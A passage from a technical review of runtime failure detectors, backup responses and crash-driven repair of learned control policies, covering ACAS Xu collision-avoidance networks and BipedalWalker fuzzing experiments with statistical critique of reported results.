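Suppose a delivery robot completes 98.4% of its runs and crashes in the other 1.6%. Its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. After an alarm, the backup prevents every crash but completes only 40% of deliveries. On runs the policy would have completed, false alarms lower the completion rate by 5% × (100% − 40%), or three percentage points. Over all runs, crashes fall from 1.6% to 0.08%, and completed deliveries fall from 98.4% to about 96.1%, a drop that a test of the policy alone would miss.

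*J*_backup includes whatever happens after control returns to the policy, so a false alarm reduces performance less if the backup hands control back quickly. In the rover experiment, the backup was in control for an average of 156 steps in each run where it took over, longer than the initial policy's average test run of 139 steps. Switching more precisely also reduces the loss. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a method called gatekeeper, which leaves the policy in control as long as it can certify that running the policy for some further time, then the backup, would be safe.

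### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the cost of acting on alarms for the general-purpose robot policies discussed in the previous section. They count everything in resets. Putting the scene back and starting again costs one reset, and a typical successful run costs 0.1 in time. If the robot stops and resets at every alarm, the highest false positive rate at which the detector still pays for itself is

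*F*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *R* × *S*/*L*

As before, *p* is the failure rate and *R* is recall. *S* is the time saved by stopping a failing run early, and *L* is the extra loss from stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs on altered versions of simulated tabletop tasks. A simple detector that measures how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre caught 88% of the failures. Its alarm came on average at step 133 of 220, so each caught failure saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets. The formula gives a break-even false positive rate of 1.0%, but the detector's actual rate was 7.25%. Using it raised the average work per completed task, counting both steps and resets, by 28% compared with never intervening.

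Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false positive rate of about 3% or lower on these tasks. A detector modelled on SAFE did worse than the simple one, because a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5% on held-out runs. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

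These results depend heavily on the kind of failure. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so an alarm could save only time. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and each correct alarm prevented it, the same calculation would give the simple detector a break-even rate of about 11%, and its rate of 7.25% would be worth accepting. The detector also becomes more valuable when the policy is worse. With deliberately weakened policies, the SAFE-style detector lowered the cost in three of six evaluations.

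### Choosing a response

Stopping and switching to a backup are two of several possible responses to an alarm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lost time or a failed run | The system can't stay still safely |
| Backup controller | Weaker performance until control returns | The system has already left the recoverable region |
| Human takeover | A person's time and attention | The danger develops faster than the person can react |
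| Replan or retry | Usually a short delay | The policy makes the same mistake again, or the damage is done |

Blocking a command doesn't necessarily stop a machine. A car with no new command keeps rolling, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safe stopping as a goal that a controller must actively reach. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and some systems can stop only for a while. For example, turning off an insulin pump protects a patient from low blood glucose, but glucose can then rise past the upper limit, which the backup controller's definition of safety doesn't include.

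A landing aircraft also can't wait for a clearer picture. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors on an image-recognition model for landing that errs on about 20% of images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define this cost as the monitor's negative effect on the system's performance. If the monitors rejected too many images in a row, the aircraft would need another source of guidance or would have to abandon the landing.

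Human takeover suits slow tasks such as tidying a table, but it wouldn't have helped in the driving scenarios where ProbGuard gave less than a second of warning. Needless calls also tire the person who answers them, and *EqC* (2026) identifies detectors of unfamiliar scenes as one source of these calls.

Retrying is often the least disruptive response for a robot arm. The method in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) adds a recovery instruction to the original instruction and lets the same policy continue. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that pauses, then shifts its position slightly, and returns to a known safe state only if neither helps. When the response is less disruptive, the alarm can be more sensitive, though this can add many alarms. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a detector that triggers backtracking caught 80% of failures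 with a 2.0% false positive rate, or 96% with a 6.1% rate at a lower threshold. In the test set of 2,772 runs, of which 135 failed, the lower threshold catches about 22 more failures and raises about 108 more false alarms.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared responses by restoring saved moments from failed runs and retrying from each. They counted a moment as recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of success within the remaining time. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, 14 had a recoverable moment if the policy continued, and 33 had one if the robot first paused, released any object it held and pulled back its arm. Using this scripted sequence instead of a full reset also cut the overhead from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But on the most heavily weakened version of the policy, the script reduced the number of runs with a recoverable moment from 51 to 41 out of 87.

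## ACAS Xu: repairing a collision-avoidance network with crashes found by fuzzing

An aircraft on a collision course may not be able to pause and retry as a robot arm can, so its policy needs to choose well the first time. Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu neural networks using the crashes that MDPFuzz had found in them. When they ran the fuzzer again, it found 79% fewer crashes, and the average reward on ordinary runs was almost unchanged. They conclude that the repair made the networks more robust without sacrificing accuracy, but the evidence from ordinary runs is too weak to rule out new crashes.

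### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues advisories on how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The five advisories are no turn ("clear of conflict"), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The advisory depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

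The original system chooses an advisory using a table that stores a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of these variables. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table takes up over 2 GB, but older avionics computers need it to be smaller than about 120 MB. They trained a single 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory.

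Splitting the work among smaller networks removed the delay, because only one of them has to run for any given state. There are 45 networks because each handles one of nine time intervals and one of five previous advisories, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Each of Julian and colleagues' small networks has about 11,000 parameters.

A network can match the table's scores closely and still pick the wrong advisory. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at −1.0 and a strong left turn at −1.2. A network that estimates −1.15 and −1.05 is off by only 0.15 on each score, but it picks the strong turn instead of the weak one. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating another's. With the single large network, this preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories,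 compared with 72–74% without the heavier penalty.

They then compared the table with three versions of the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come dangerously close. In a reversal, the system changes the direction of its turn.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
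| First networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Networks trained on smoother scores | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Final networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues improved them by removing a sharp jump in the training scores, then training on the advisories the system gives after its designers' final adjustments. The final networks were about as safe as the table, and the difference of 21 near-collisions could easily be due to chance.

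The first networks also gave fewer alerts than the table, which would look like an improvement to anyone measuring only unnecessary disruption. A repair could do the opposite and avoid collisions by ordering more turns.

### Errors where a turn is needed

A network can agree with the table on average and still make frequent errors in dangerous situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with 92 to 99% of the table's "clear of conflict" advisories, but with only 57 to 70% of its turn advisories. If nine in ten states needed no turn, the first of these networks would agree with the table about 94% of the time.

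Some of these errors may be mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. Some may also come from using different versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues' tables cover about 450 million states in total, nearly four times as many as the one Julian and colleagues describe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, provide separate evidence that the networks can fail to prevent a collision. They analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together and found the system unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

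### The repair

Pang and colleagues took 13,600 frames from crashing runs and labelled each by hand with an action that would avoid the collision. Each ACAS Xu run lasts 100 frames, so these frames equal 136 complete runs, which is about the number of crashes found in one 12-hour search. They added 13,600 frames from randomly sampled runs and fine-tuned the networks on the mixture.

The random frames are meant to preserve the networks' existing behaviour, because changing a weight in response to one state can also affect distant states. Julian and colleagues saw this when they removed connections from their large network, which changed the advisories in scattered places across the whole state space. But 13,600 frames are few for this purpose. Divided evenly among the networks, they would give each one about 300 examples to represent some 2.7 million states in the table.

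The lookup table already contains an advisory for every state, but Pang and colleagues don't report whether it would have avoided the same collisions. If it would have, repairing the networks with hand labels probably made them match the table more closely. If not, the hand labels made them depart from a system that engineers had tested in millions of encounters.

The repair may also have distorted the scores. ACAS Xu combines them across several estimates of an uncertain position or across several intruders. Julian and colleagues rejected a training loss that rewards only the correct choice of advisory, because it ignores the scores' values. If the fine-tuning used such a loss, the networks could do well with perfect sensors and one intruder but worse with uncertain positions or several intruders.

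MDPFuzz found 139 crashes in 12 hours before the repair and 29 afterwards. In three searches of the original networks, the number of crashes had a standard deviation of about 13, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. We can't tell from the totals whether the 29 crashes come from old faults that survived or new ones that the repair introduced.

### What an average reward can hide

To check normal performance, Pang and colleagues ran both versions from 3,000 randomly selected starts that didn't lead to crashes. The average reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after.

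As in the highway example, rare crashes barely lower the average, and small gains elsewhere can hide them completely. If ordinary runs gain *g* points on average, and *k* of *n* runs now crash at a cost of *L* points each, the average changes by

*g* − *kL*/*n*

Suppose a crash lowers a run's reward by 100 points. Three new crashes in 3,000 runs would lower the average reward by only 0.1. With a gain of 0.11 points per run elsewhere, about 0.4% of the average reward, the average would still rise by the 0.01 that Pang and colleagues report.

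A count of crashes in the 3,000 repaired runs would have been more informative. If the starts were safe for the original networks, any crash after the repair would be a new fault. But if Pang and colleagues also left out starts that crashed after the repair, the comparison couldn't show new crashes.

The average reward also doesn't measure how often the network chooses the same advisory as the table, which is the usual measure of accuracy for these networks. It doesn't separate near-collisions from alerts and reversals either, whereas Julian and colleagues' tests did.

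### The rule of three

Even if none of the 3,000 repaired runs had crashed, the true crash rate could be higher than zero. If each run has a probability *p* of crashing, the probability of seeing no crash in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate after *n* runs without a crash is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%, or 10 crashes per 10,000 runs.

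That is nearly seven times the rate of near-collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations, about 1.5 per 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two groups simulated different encounters. If a repair doubled that rate by adding another 1.5 crashes per 10,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 64% chance of including none of the added crashes.

Lowering the bound to 1.5 per 10,000 takes 20,000 runs without a crash. This would have been feasible, since MDPFuzz tested about 13,500 mutants per hour on ACAS Xu. At that speed, 3,000 runs take about 13 minutes and 20,000 take about an hour and a half.

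### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Engineers can use a non-inferiority test to check that a repair doesn't raise the crash rate too much, since finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't establish that they are equally safe. They first choose a margin, the largest increase in the crash rate that they would accept, then run both versions and calculate a confidence interval for the increase. The repair passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

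If both versions have a low crash rate *p* and the margin is Δ, each needs about this many runs:

*n* = 12.4 × *p*/Δ²

With this many runs, a repair that doesn't change the crash rate has an 80% chance of passing, while one that raises it by the full margin has a 5% chance. The table assumes a crash rate of 1.5 per 10,000 and 13,500 runs per hour.

| Largest acceptable increase | Runs per version | Time per version |
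|---|---|---|
| 100% (1.5 more crashes per 10,000 runs) | 82,000 | 6 hours |
| 50% (0.75 more) | 330,000 | 1 day |
| 10% (0.15 more) | 8.2 million | 25 days |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. Using the same starts for both versions can reduce that number, because only starts whose outcome changes add noise to the comparison. Julian and colleagues' 10 million encounters would be enough even for the strictest margin in the table.

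The margin should depend on how often the policy will meet ordinary conditions relative to hard cases. A repair that prevents most crashes in rare encounters could still cause more crashes overall if it slightly raises the crash rate in common ones.

### Tests that the repair didn't face

Pang and colleagues reran only MDPFuzz on the repaired networks. They could also have run the version without the density estimate, a harsher test that found far more ACAS Xu crashes in Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication.

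The repair also stopped after one round. Labelling the 29 remaining crashes and fine-tuning again would have tested whether the number of crashes keeps falling or each round replaces old faults with new ones.

Pang and colleagues did not repair the four other policies. They chose ACAS Xu because it is safety-critical and its networks are simple, and they expect the same method to work elsewhere. They note that training the reinforcement-learning policy for CARLA takes 57 days. Hand-labelling might be an even greater obstacle, because a person can choose one of five turns for an aircraft but would find it much harder to write down the right leg movements for a stumbling robot. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found an average of 124 crashes per search, which together could contain up to 37,200 frames.

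### The CureFuzz repair

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* applies Pang and colleagues' procedure to the same ACAS Xu networks, but uses crashes found by its own fuzzer, CureFuzz. After the repair, CureFuzz found 55 crashes of four distinct types. The paper reports a 73% reduction in crashes.

That percentage implies about 204 crashes before the repair. CureFuzz found an average of 268 crashes over five searches of the original networks, and a drop from 268 to 55 would be 79%. The repair used crashes from the median search, whose exact count isn't given. The number of distinct crash types had averaged 12 to 17, depending on the size of the grid cells used to count them, so the repair probably removed whole groups of crashes as well as near-duplicates.

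The paper reports no reward or crash rate for ordinary runs, so it doesn't show whether the repair affected normal performance. It also reports no test of each fuzzer on the networks repaired with the other's crashes. CureFuzz had found 46% more crashes than MDPFuzz in the original networks, so it would have been a demanding test of Pang and colleagues' repair.

The 55 crashes here and the 29 in the earlier experiment don't show which repair worked better, because MDPFuzz found an average of 183 crashes in the original networks in this study, compared with 136 in Pang and colleagues' own searches.

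### Repair without hand-labelling

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, developed a method at Graz University of Technology that finds correct actions by search. They tested it on the video game Super Mario Bros. and on gridworlds, simple mazes with hazards such as lava. The method works as follows:

1. A search tries sequences of actions until one completes the task. Whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries something else. The places it backs up to become test cases, because they are close to danger but the successful run escapes from them.
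2. A fuzzer mutates and recombines the successful run's actions to produce many other successful runs, which serve as demonstrations.
3. The policy takes over at each test case and plays for a limited number of steps. It fails if it reaches an unsafe state.
4. Retraining mixes demonstrations from around the failed test cases with the policy's own recent experience. The policy then practises in the game for 5,000 episodes.
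5. If the new policy still fails any tests, another round covers both the old and the new failures.

In step 4, the share of demonstrations in each batch rises gradually from zero to a half over the first 200,000 updates, to avoid disrupting the policy. After 100,000 updates, for example, eight of the 32 examples in each batch are demonstrations and the other 24 come from the policy's own play.

On the third level of Super Mario Bros., the original policy played badly. One round of repair brought the test failures close to zero, but the reward remained low because the policy kept failing at a point that no test case covered. Tappler and colleagues then added demonstrations from around that point, and a second round of repair raised the reward while the failure rate stayed low.

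The fourth level is a better test of whether repair harms a good policy, since the original already earned a high reward. The first round fixed most of the old failures but caused so many new ones that the policy became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of the new failures, though one test case still failed in three of five repeated experiments. Pang and colleagues stopped after one round, which on this level would have left the policy less safe than the original.

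As a control, Tappler and colleagues gave the original policy 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training, as many as the fuzzing and two rounds of repair used in total. This did not improve safety on the third level and could reduce it on the fourth. The benefit of repair therefore seems to come from the demonstrations and not just from extra training.

In the one gridworld they repaired, the policy also reached its goal in fewer steps afterwards. According to the paper's text, 16% of tests failed before the repair and 0.62% failed after it. But the accompanying chart only goes up to about 3%, so the 16% is probably a misprint for 1.6%. In that case, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 26.

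The method needs a simulator in which a search can find a successful run, and all of the method's test cases lie along that run. A Mario level has one starting point and a fairly fixed route, so these tests can cover much of what the policy will encounter. Aircraft can meet at any angle and speed, so ACAS Xu would need searches from many starting points.

### Correcting the networks without retraining

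ACAS Xu's networks imitate a table that still exists, which allows a kind of repair that most policies can't use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that divides the state space into boxes and uses a verification tool to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box are consistent with the table's. Where they may differ, the system can keep that part of the table and use it instead of the network. The network's weights don't change, so correcting one box can't introduce a fault in another.

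Adding a safety net to the networks takes much more memory. For each previous advisory, Boniol and colleagues put the original table at 944 MB, the networks at about 0.5 MB, and the networks with a safety net at 65 MB or more. Their alternative uses no network and needs 1.8 to 2.8 MB. It stores the table's choices as a diagram of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table in every stored state, but it doesn't keep the scores, so it can't yet handle several intruders at once.

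An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the original. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten expected behaviours that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, and four of the ten failed on at least one table. They leave open whether the tables or the expectations are wrong.

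## BipedalWalker, July 2026: repairs and crash predictors compared across six fuzzers

Pang and colleagues tested their repaired ACAS Xu networks only with the fuzzer that had supplied the crashes, and they checked ordinary behaviour only through an average reward. For BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues made six repaired versions of the walking robot's policy, each using crashes from a different fuzzer, and tested every version with all six fuzzers. They also ran each version on 1,000 random configurations and counted the regression faults. The original policy failed 16 of the 1,000.

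The researchers also tested the search methods on two other policies but repaired only this one. They considered Mountain-Car too simple for a meaningful test of repair, and training for CARLA would have taken more than a month. All the results below on repairs and crash predictors therefore come from a single walking policy.

### Searching for falls

Each test sets 15 numbers that describe the terrain, and a crash means the robot falls within 300 steps. CARL, a version of the simulator with adjustable physics, lists a default of 50 steps per second, so a test covers at most six seconds of walking. A fall counts as a fault only if a second policy, trained with a different algorithm, stays upright on the same terrain. The second policy had a 0% failure rate in random testing, so this check probably discards few genuine faults.

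One of the six methods is plain random testing. The other five are fuzzers:

- MDPFuzz, in the updated version that followed the 2024 replication study.
- CureFuzz, which uses a curiosity score to favour unfamiliar situations.
- QDFuzz, which looks for crashes that differ from one another in how the robot behaves.
- G-Model, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to produce unusual test conditions.
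- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones.

Each method searched for 12 hours, and the table gives averages over five searches.

| Method | Tests | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 tests | Groups of similar falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 33 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 18 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 56 | 16.4 |
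| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 10 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 11 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 13 | 2.0 |

Random testing beats four of the five fuzzers, mainly because it spends no time choosing its tests. Three of the fuzzers also find fewer crashes per test than random testing does, so speed isn't their only problem. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) suggest that guidance can fail because a well-trained policy earns a high reward in nearly every run, which gives a fuzzer that follows rewards little information for choosing tests. Their method starts with the conditions that make the task hardest, and they report that it uses less than half the resources of random testing.

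The crash totals include many near-duplicates, because two falls count as different if either the starting conditions or the robot's path differs. When Kang and colleagues grouped the falls by path, MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes formed only about 13 groups.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of its five searches, and each search began with 1,000 seeds. It stopped before the 12 hours were over, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the way it discards seeds. It probably discards a seed after one crash. If so, it can't find more crashes than it has seeds, however bad the policy is.

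### Fine-tuning on the crashes

For each repair, Kang and colleagues filled a store with 10,000 transitions from crashing runs and 90,000 from the policy's original training. A transition is a record of one step, with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. Crash transitions had a sampling weight of 10 and normal ones a weight of 1, so the share of training examples that came from crashes was

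(10,000 × 10) / (10,000 × 10 + 90,000 × 1) = 53%

The policy then went through 50,000 updates using only this store, without taking a single new step in the simulator.

Pang and colleagues' hand labels and Tappler and colleagues' demonstrations gave the policy better actions to copy. A crash transition contains only what the policy did before it fell and the reward that followed. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* documentation lists a 100-point penalty for falling. The policy can learn from a crash transition that an action was bad, but it must use its own value estimates to find a better one and can't try it out.

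The changes to the policy were small. The learning rate was 10⁻⁷, and with Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The 50,000 updates together could therefore move a weight by at most about 0.005.

Each fuzzer had the same quota of transitions, however many crashes it found. SeqDivFuzz found 85 crashes before the repair. If all its transitions came from those crashes, each crash supplied about 118 transitions. At that rate, MDPFuzz would have needed only about 1% of its 8,952 crashes to fill its quota.

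### Testing each repair with every method

The first row of the next table gives the number of crashes each method found in the original policy. The other rows give the change after each repair, so a plus sign means the method found more crashes than before. Bold figures come from testing a repair with the method that supplied the crashes for that repair.

| Source of the crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
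|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4,399 | 8,952 | 804 | 773 | 85 | 2,418 |
| Random testing | **−8.1%** | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | **−19.5%** | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | **0.0%** | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | **−14.1%** | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | **−11.8%** | −79.5% |
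| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | **−41.5%** |

The bold figures, which correspond to the test that Pang and colleagues ran, range from no change to a 41.5% reduction. Of the other 30 figures, 12 are increases. For example, after the repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more crashes than before, while CureFuzz found the same number as before.

The repair that used SeqDivFuzz's crashes is the only one after which no fuzzer found more crashes than before. The paper's text gives the improvements from this repair as 17.5% to 79.5%, but four of the six figures in its table are below 17.5%, and the lowest is 2.0%.

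The CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz columns contain little information. CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 crashes in every version of the policy, as expected if its supply of seeds limits the total, so its 0.0% doesn't show that the repair failed. SeqDivFuzz found so few crashes that chance strongly affects its results. In the five cases where its count rose, it found 98 to 105 crashes, close to its average of 97 in the earlier searches of the unrepaired policy. The starting count of 85 was probably low by chance.

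When each repair is tested only against its own fuzzer, QDFuzz's has the largest reduction in crashes, 41.5%. But almost any repair of this policy seems to do well against QDFuzz. In the last column, four of the other five repairs reduced QDFuzz's count by even more, and the repair using SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced it by 79.5%. These results don't support Kang and colleagues' explanation, which credits the diversity of QDFuzz's crashes. The policy repaired with those crashes also did worse than the original under both random testing and MDPFuzz.

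Kang and colleagues attribute the increases to overfitting, in which the policy adapts to one fuzzer's unusual crashes and loses some of its ability elsewhere. This is plausible for G-Model, because repair with its crashes made the policy better under G-Model and worse under random testing. Overfitting is harder to establish for CureFuzz, because the repair brought no measurable gain on CureFuzz's own test.

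The size of the increases also depends on which baseline is used. In 12 hours, random testing found 4,399 crashes in the original policy in the repair experiment, but 8,026 in the main comparison. QDFuzz found 2,418 and 7,330. The paper doesn't explain these differences. Measured against 8,026, even the 6,502 crashes that random testing found after the CureFuzz repair would be an improvement. The lower figures are probably the right baseline, because the searches before and after repair used identical settings.

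Comparing two repairs within a column avoids this problem. Random testing found 6,502 crashes after the CureFuzz repair, 79% more than the 3,629 it found after the SeqDivFuzz repair. In the main comparison, five random-testing searches of the same policy differed by only about 1%, so the two repaired policies almost certainly differ. It is unclear whether the choice of crashes caused this difference. Fine-tuning the policy twice on the same crashes might also produce two quite different policies, and the table doesn't include the spread across repeated repairs. A seventh policy, fine-tuned on 100,000 normal transitions and no crashes, would have shown how much of the change comes from fine-tuning alone.

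### Fixed and newly broken configurations

The 1,000 random configurations are meant to test clean performance. After the repair with MDPFuzz's crashes, the policy failed 1.3% of them, and Kang and colleagues report a regression rate of 0.9%. That rate must be a share of configurations rather than failures, since 0.9% of 13 failures is about a tenth of a failure. They may have divided by all 1,000 configurations or by the 984 that the original policy passed, but either gives nine regression faults after rounding.

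Nine of the 13 failures are new. The other four were among the original policy's 16 failures, so the repair fixed 12. The table gives the same calculation for every repair. Its last column is explained below.

| Source of the crashes used for repair | Failures after repair | Still failing | Fixed | Newly broken | Mid-*p* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 0.07 |
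| MDPFuzz | 13 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 0.52 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 0.85 |
| G-Model | 13 | 2 | 14 | 11 | 0.56 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0.93 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 4 | 12 | 15 | 0.57 |

A repair can break as many configurations as it fixes and leave the failure rate unchanged. In the SeqDivFuzz row, the policy fails 1.6% of configurations both before and after the repair, but 14 of the 16 failures after the repair are new. The QDFuzz repair, which had the largest reduction on its own fuzzer, fixed 12 configurations and broke 15, so failures rose from 16 to 19.

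McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such a change could be due to chance. It ignores every configuration whose outcome stayed the same. If the repair left the underlying failure rate unchanged, each configuration that did change was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* fixed and *c* newly broken configurations, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

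For the MDPFuzz repair, this is (12 − 9)/√21, or 0.65. A value above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

The formula is an approximation, and with so few changes an exact calculation is easy. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 in 21 coin tosses has a probability of 0.66. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that this exact test is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* value, which subtracts the probability of the observed split. Exactly nine heads in 21 tosses has a probability of 0.14, so the mid-*p* value is 0.66 − 0.14 = 0.52.

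Neither the fall from 16 to 13 nor the rise from 16 to 19 is distinguishable from chance. With 21 changed configurations, a repair would have had to fix at least 16 of them for its effect to be significant. The repair with crashes from random testing came closest to significance, with a mid-*p* value of 0.07, and it made the policy worse. But among six repairs, one value that low isn't surprising.

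The MDPFuzz repair still has nine real regression faults, since the repaired policy fell on nine terrains that the original had crossed. The test only concerns whether the repair changed the overall failure rate.

The nine faults might still have little to do with what the policy learned from the crashes. All six repairs fixed most of the original failures and replaced them with new ones, regardless of which crashes they used. Many of these terrains are probably borderline cases where almost any small change to the weights would change the outcome. The standard simulator also gives the robot a small random push at the start of each run. If the test didn't hold that push constant, even the unrepaired policy would fail on somewhat different terrains the second time. Running the original policy twice on the same 1,000 configurations would show whether this happens.

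### A larger test of clean performance

Random testing samples terrains and counts falls without searching for weaknesses. Its column in the cross-testing table therefore also measures clean performance, with hundreds of times more runs than the fixed set of 1,000.

The two measures give different results. After the G-Model repair, failures on the fixed set fell from 16 to 13, but random testing found 27.6% more crashes. Kang and colleagues list G-Model among the repairs that may have harmed the policy. After the CureFuzz repair, the fixed set had one more failure, while random testing found 47.8% more crashes. Random testing deserves more weight because it is the larger test. By that measure, three of the six repairs worsened clean performance, provided the baseline of 4,399 is right.

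Chance doesn't easily explain one of the disagreements. After the repair that used crashes from random testing, the same method found 8.1% fewer crashes, which suggests about 15 to 17 failures in 1,000 configurations. The fixed set had 26, and the probability of 26 or more at the expected rate is at most about 2%. Random testing may sample terrains somewhat differently from the fixed set, or the two figures may come from different rounds of fine-tuning.

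A bigger fixed set would have taken very little extra time. Random testing ran about 37,000 tests an hour in the main comparison, so 1,000 configurations take less than two minutes, while each fuzzer ran for up to 12 hours per policy.

### Predicting crashes from 25 steps

Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train detectors, one for each search method. Each detector takes the observations and actions from a window of 25 consecutive steps and classifies them as coming from a crashing run or a safe one. Windows from crashing runs cover the last 25 steps before the crash, while those from safe runs are chosen at random. Each dataset has 3,000 windows, 30% of them from crashing runs. The set-up follows an earlier detector, DRLFailureMonitor. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since built a successor to it in *FMMDP*.

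Each detector was then tested on crashes from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.17% to 100% over the 36 combinations. The false positive rate was below 1% in 28 of them and reached 5.16% in the worst case.

An accuracy of 93% is less impressive than it sounds, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 70% of the time. The share of crashes that a detector misses follows from its error rate *E* and false positive rate *F*:

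missed crashes = (*E* − 0.7*F*) / 0.3

The detector trained on crashes from random testing and tested on CureFuzz's has an error rate of 6.83% and a false positive rate of 0.24%. It therefore misses (6.83 − 0.17)/0.3, or about 22%, of the crashes. The table gives recall calculated this way for several combinations.

| Trained on crashes from | Tested on crashes from | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall |
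|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | MDPFuzz | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SeqDivFuzz | Random testing | 99.83% | 0.23% | about 100% |
| G-Model | G-Model | 96.83% | 2.35% | about 95% |
| CureFuzz | G-Model | 95.00% | 5.16% | about 95% |
| QDFuzz | G-Model | 94.00% | 0.23% | about 81% |
| Random testing | CureFuzz | 93.17% | 0.24% | about 78% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 600 windows, about 420 of them safe. If so, a false positive rate of 0.24% is one false alarm, and a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

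The detector in the fourth row, trained on CureFuzz's crashes, has about 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. At this policy's natural failure rate of 1.6%, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

That figure is for single windows, but a detector in use would score the robot continuously. A safe run of 300 steps contains 12 non-overlapping windows. If false alarms were independent across windows, a rate of 5.16% per window would produce at least one false alarm in 47% of safe runs, and a rate of 0.24% would do so in about 3%. The true figures could be higher because a continuous detector also scores overlapping windows, or lower because windows from the same run tend to resemble each other.

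### The last half-second before a fall

At 50 steps per second, 25 steps last half a second. A crash in BipedalWalker occurs when the robot's body touches the ground, and a body takes time to fall. In CARL's list of defaults, each of a leg's two segments is 1.13 units long, and gravity is 10 units per second squared. If the legs gave way completely, the body would drop from a height *h* of about 2.27 units in

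*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(4.54/10) ≈ 0.67 seconds

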